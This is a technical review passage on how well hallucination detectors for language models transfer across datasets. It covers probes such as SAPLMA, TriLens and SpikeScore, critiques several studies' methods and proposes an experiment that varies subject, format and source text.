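Dubanowska and colleagues took detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. This should have been an easier transfer, because SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, has the same form as RAGTruth's question-answering task. With Llama 2 7B, the detectors did little better than guessing. A linear probe scored 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and SAPLMA 0.55. The linear probe also scored 0.51 when trained only on RAGTruth's question answering, the part most like SQuAD.

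The linear probe's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Its published AUCs almost always equal its average recall over the two classes, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a probe scores every SQuAD answer between 0.6 and 0.9, with every wrong answer above every right one. Its ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every answer, so an AUC calculated from those verdicts is 0.5. SAPLMA did flag nearly every SQuAD answer, so thresholds evidently failed to carry over. The AUCs of SAPLMA and ReDeEP appear to use the full range of scores, so their low values are better evidence that the ranking failed too.

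The labels also differ. In RAGTruth, people marked any unsupported words in a response. For SQuAD, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer. A response that gives the right answer but adds an invented detail would count as an error in RAGTruth but perhaps not in SQuAD.

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on the others, using the layer that worked best on the whole dataset. SAPLMA averaged 0.56 on the task it was trained on and 0.55 on the other two. This comparison is weak evidence about transfer, because SAPLMA had almost no skill even on its training task.

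ReDeEP has no classifier to train, but it has settings to tune. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.62 on Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, when the researchers tuned it on Dolly, and 0.50 when they tuned it on RAGTruth. A method can therefore overfit a dataset even if it learns no direction from labelled examples.

### Directions that hardly overlap

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared more directly what probes learn from different datasets. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The datasets supply both correct and hallucinated responses, so the models only had to read them. For each dataset, the researchers calculated δ, the difference between the average hidden states for correct and hallucinated responses, as a difference-of-means probe does.

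Scoring responses by their position along this one line gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a linear probe that could use every direction.

When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.50, which they take as evidence that the signal depends on δ. But the test used logistic regression, which was bound to give this result. Removing δ gives the two groups the same average, and logistic regression then fits best with every weight set to zero. This would happen whether δ represented one signal of error or a mixture of several.

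The comparison between datasets is more informative. The researchers measured how similar two directions were by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.10 to 0.13, depending on the model, while two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.013. When the researchers split TruthfulQA into halves with different categories of question, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.85.

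Lee and colleagues infer that each type of hallucination has its own direction. But the halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a source, so a direction tied to either of these would match across the halves just as well. A small test by the same researchers makes this explanation more likely. On Qwen2.5 7B, a probe scored 0.94 on TruthfulQA's supplied answers. The direction from those answers scored 0.48 on answers the model had generated itself, and the directions from the two kinds of answer had a cosine of −0.10. The subject matter was the same, so separate directions for separate kinds of knowledge can't explain the failure.

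A cosine of 0.12 also leaves room for a shared signal. Suppose the directions from datasets A and B each combine a common part s with a part of their own:

δ(A) = s + a

δ(B) = s + b

If s, a and b are mutually perpendicular and both directions have length 1, the cosine equals the squared length of s. A cosine of 0.12 then means that s has length √0.12, or about 0.35, so the part common to both directions could be more than a third as long as each direction.

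If the hidden states vary equally in every direction, and the two groups lie d standard deviations apart along a probe's line, then

ROC-AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lee and colleagues found that d averaged about 1.5 along δ. A probe trained on A would have a d of 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18 on B, and a ROC-AUC of 0.55. A probe that used only s would have a d of 0.52 and a ROC-AUC of 0.64. Averaging the directions from ten such datasets would bring out more of s and give about 0.61. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore compatible with a modest common signal that training on a single dataset would hide.

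### The negation test

Dubanowska and colleagues describe an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) changed only the grammar of the test sentences, by negating them. The accuracy of the SAPLMA probe fell to chance. The probe had apparently learned something like "true and contains no negation".

A simple model shows how this could happen even if the probe had partly learned truth. Suppose its score adds a signal for truth to a signal for whether two names belong together:

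| Statement | Truth | Names belong together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zürich is in Switzerland | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Zürich is in Norway | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Zürich is not in Norway | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Zürich is not in Switzerland | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe separates the first two statements perfectly but can't separate the last two. Training it on both affirmative and negated statements would make the second signal useless and leave truth as the better predictor. The negation test therefore shows what a probe learned from a narrow training set, but the model might still represent truth in a way that covers both forms.

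Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. A direction that detects the word "not" separates every statement from its negation, so it perfectly meets the objective of contrast-consistent search. Dubanowska and colleagues cite evidence that the method picks out negated sentences.

### Detectors that carry over

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer with a detector that ignores most of what the hidden states contain. At each layer, TriLens takes the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward part and the running total that the model passes on to the next layer. It applies the model's final output step to each of the three to get probabilities for the next token, then keeps only the entropy of those probabilities. For a model with 28 layers, this gives a small classifier 84 numbers to use, compared with thousands in a single hidden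 state.

The researchers trained detectors on one of four question-answering benchmarks and tested them on all four:

| Detector | Same benchmark | Other benchmarks | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 | 14% |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 | 27% |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 | 36% |

ICR Probe, like TriLens, summarises each layer in a few numbers, but it measures how the layer updates the hidden state. Both lost less skill than SAPLMA, which uses the hidden state itself. One likely reason is that entropy stays the same whichever words the model is choosing between, so it contains less information about the subject of the question.

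The benchmarks are also similar. All four contain English questions with short answers, half of which are wrong, and HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, another of the four. The models appear to have read supplied answers rather than written their own. Entropy may rise when a model reads a wrong answer it would not have chosen, but stay low when it confidently writes a wrong answer itself. Yang and colleagues treat their result as a test of switching between benchmarks and don't claim that the detector will work on all data.

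Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, used more varied tasks: trivia, common sense, multilingual reading, dialogue and two kinds of mathematics. Their method, SpikeScore, continues the conversation after the model's first answer, for 20 turns in all. SAPLMA gives each turn a score S, and SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the series:

SpikeScore = maxₖ |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

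If four turns score 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the largest bend is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2. A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gives 0. The idea is that a model contradicts itself more abruptly when its first answer was wrong.

Deng and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other five. SpikeScore, which measures sudden changes in SAPLMA's scores during a conversation, averaged 0.75 to 0.79 on four models. SAPLMA's scores for single answers barely transferred, averaging 0.57 to 0.58, while ICR Probe averaged 0.74 to 0.75. Using perplexity instead of SAPLMA in SpikeScore still gave 0.72 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.64 for the perplexity of the first answer alone. Much of the shared signal therefore seems to be instability in the conversation. If so, SpikeScore would probably miss errors that a model repeats consistently.

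The paper is unclear about how it combined the test datasets. The text describes one evenly mixed pool and treats its score as equivalent to an average over datasets, while the table's caption describes an average. If the datasets were pooled, a detector could score higher by recognising which tasks are error-prone, as in RAGTruth.

The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues also separated right from wrong answers to mathematical problems, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.88, which also suggests a common signal. Recognising familiar names can't explain this result, but the probes might be detecting that a problem is difficult rather than that an answer is wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would rule this out.

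### Seventeen datasets under the same conditions

In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues trained detectors on part of each dataset, so their results don't measure transfer. They do show how well detectors can do on each kind of task when the training data matches. The table gives ROC-AUC on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Perplexity | MIND | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.78 | PRISM, 0.82 |
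| RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.65 | PRISM, 0.80 |
| News summaries | 0.64 | 0.62 | PRISM, 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.84 | MIND, 0.84 |
| Scientific theorems | 0.64 | 0.79 | PRISM, 0.81 |
| Programming | 0.64 | 0.64 | EigenScore, 0.72 |
| Tool use | 0.83 | 0.92 | SAPLMA, 0.93 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.69 | 0.73 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.74 |

Perplexity needs no training, so poor transfer can't explain why it scores 0.83 on tool use and 0.64 on summaries. Some tasks are harder than others. If a probe trained on trivia scored 0.65 on summaries, that would be close to the best result here from training on summaries, so the low score alone wouldn't show poor transfer.

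*OpenHalDet* also shows that scores from different papers are hard to compare. ICR Probe scored only 0.58 to 0.61 on the benchmark's question-answering datasets, although it had been trained on each one. Deng and colleagues tested it with the same four models on datasets it had not been trained on, and it scored 0.74 to 0.75. The two papers share four authors. A detector should not do better on unfamiliar data, so differences in the datasets, labels or implementation must have changed its score by more than 0.1. That is as large as many of the disputed transfer effects, so comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons between studies.

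### Which explanation fits best

Mixing faithfulness with factuality is probably not the main cause of the failures. SQuAD and the question-answering part of RAGTruth both test answers against a passage, yet transfer between them was poor. HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial both concern replies based on supplied knowledge, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.08 to 0.10. Each was slightly closer to the direction for TruthfulQA, which tests factuality.

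There is more evidence that format affects transfer. The negation test and the comparison of supplied with generated answers both changed the form of the text but kept the subject, and in each a probe's performance fell to chance. For the hallucination neurons, the two multiple-choice tests transferred best. But the SQuAD result shows that a similar format isn't always enough.

TriLens succeeded partly because its benchmarks were similar to one another. SAPLMA, which all three studies tested, averaged 0.68 across the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues chose. It averaged only 0.57 to 0.58 across the more varied tasks of Deng and colleagues, and scored 0.55 when transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD. Yang and colleagues' test was therefore easier, but that doesn't explain why TriLens beat SAPLMA by 0.17 on the same benchmarks.

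The evidence on whether varied training data helps is mixed. When Yang and colleagues trained one TriLens probe on all four benchmarks, it averaged 0.895, only about 0.014 below four separate probes. The signals in these benchmarks are evidently compatible, although the single probe could have learned several rules rather than one. Adding topics to the UHead detector's training data hardly helped on a new topic, but those topics all had the same format. If detectors fail mainly because the format changes, adding formats should help more than adding topics.

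A small amount of new data may not be enough to adapt a detector to a new dataset. Lee and colleagues adapted probes on Mistral 7B with 500 labelled examples from the target dataset. The adapted probes averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset. Lee and colleagues describe this as a rapid recovery, but the adapted probes achieved less than half of the fully trained probes' improvement over chance.

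### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could vary subject, format and source text independently. They might take 1,000 facts each from law, medicine and geography and write a true and a false version of every fact. Each version would appear as a plain statement, a negated statement, a multiple-choice answer and a sentence in a longer passage, both with and without a source text. A probe would train on some combinations and face new facts in the others. The explanations predict different results:

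| Change between training and test | One signal, hidden by format | A separate signal for each subject | Separate signals for factuality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subject, same format | good transfer | poor transfer | good transfer |
| New format, after training on one format | poor transfer | good transfer | good transfer |
| New format, after training on several | good transfer | good transfer | good transfer |
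| Source text added or removed | good transfer after varied training | good transfer | poor transfer |

The varied training sets should contain the same number of claims as the narrow ones, or the extra data could account for any improvement. Each result should also be compared with that of a probe trained on the target combination, because some formats may be difficult for any probe. Including a true and a false version of every fact prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising difficult subjects.

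Researchers would supply all of these claims to the model, but the small test on TruthfulQA suggests that errors a model makes itself may look different. To include those errors, researchers could sample many answers to each question and keep only the questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. That would hold difficulty constant but leave out the errors a model makes every time, which need a separate test.
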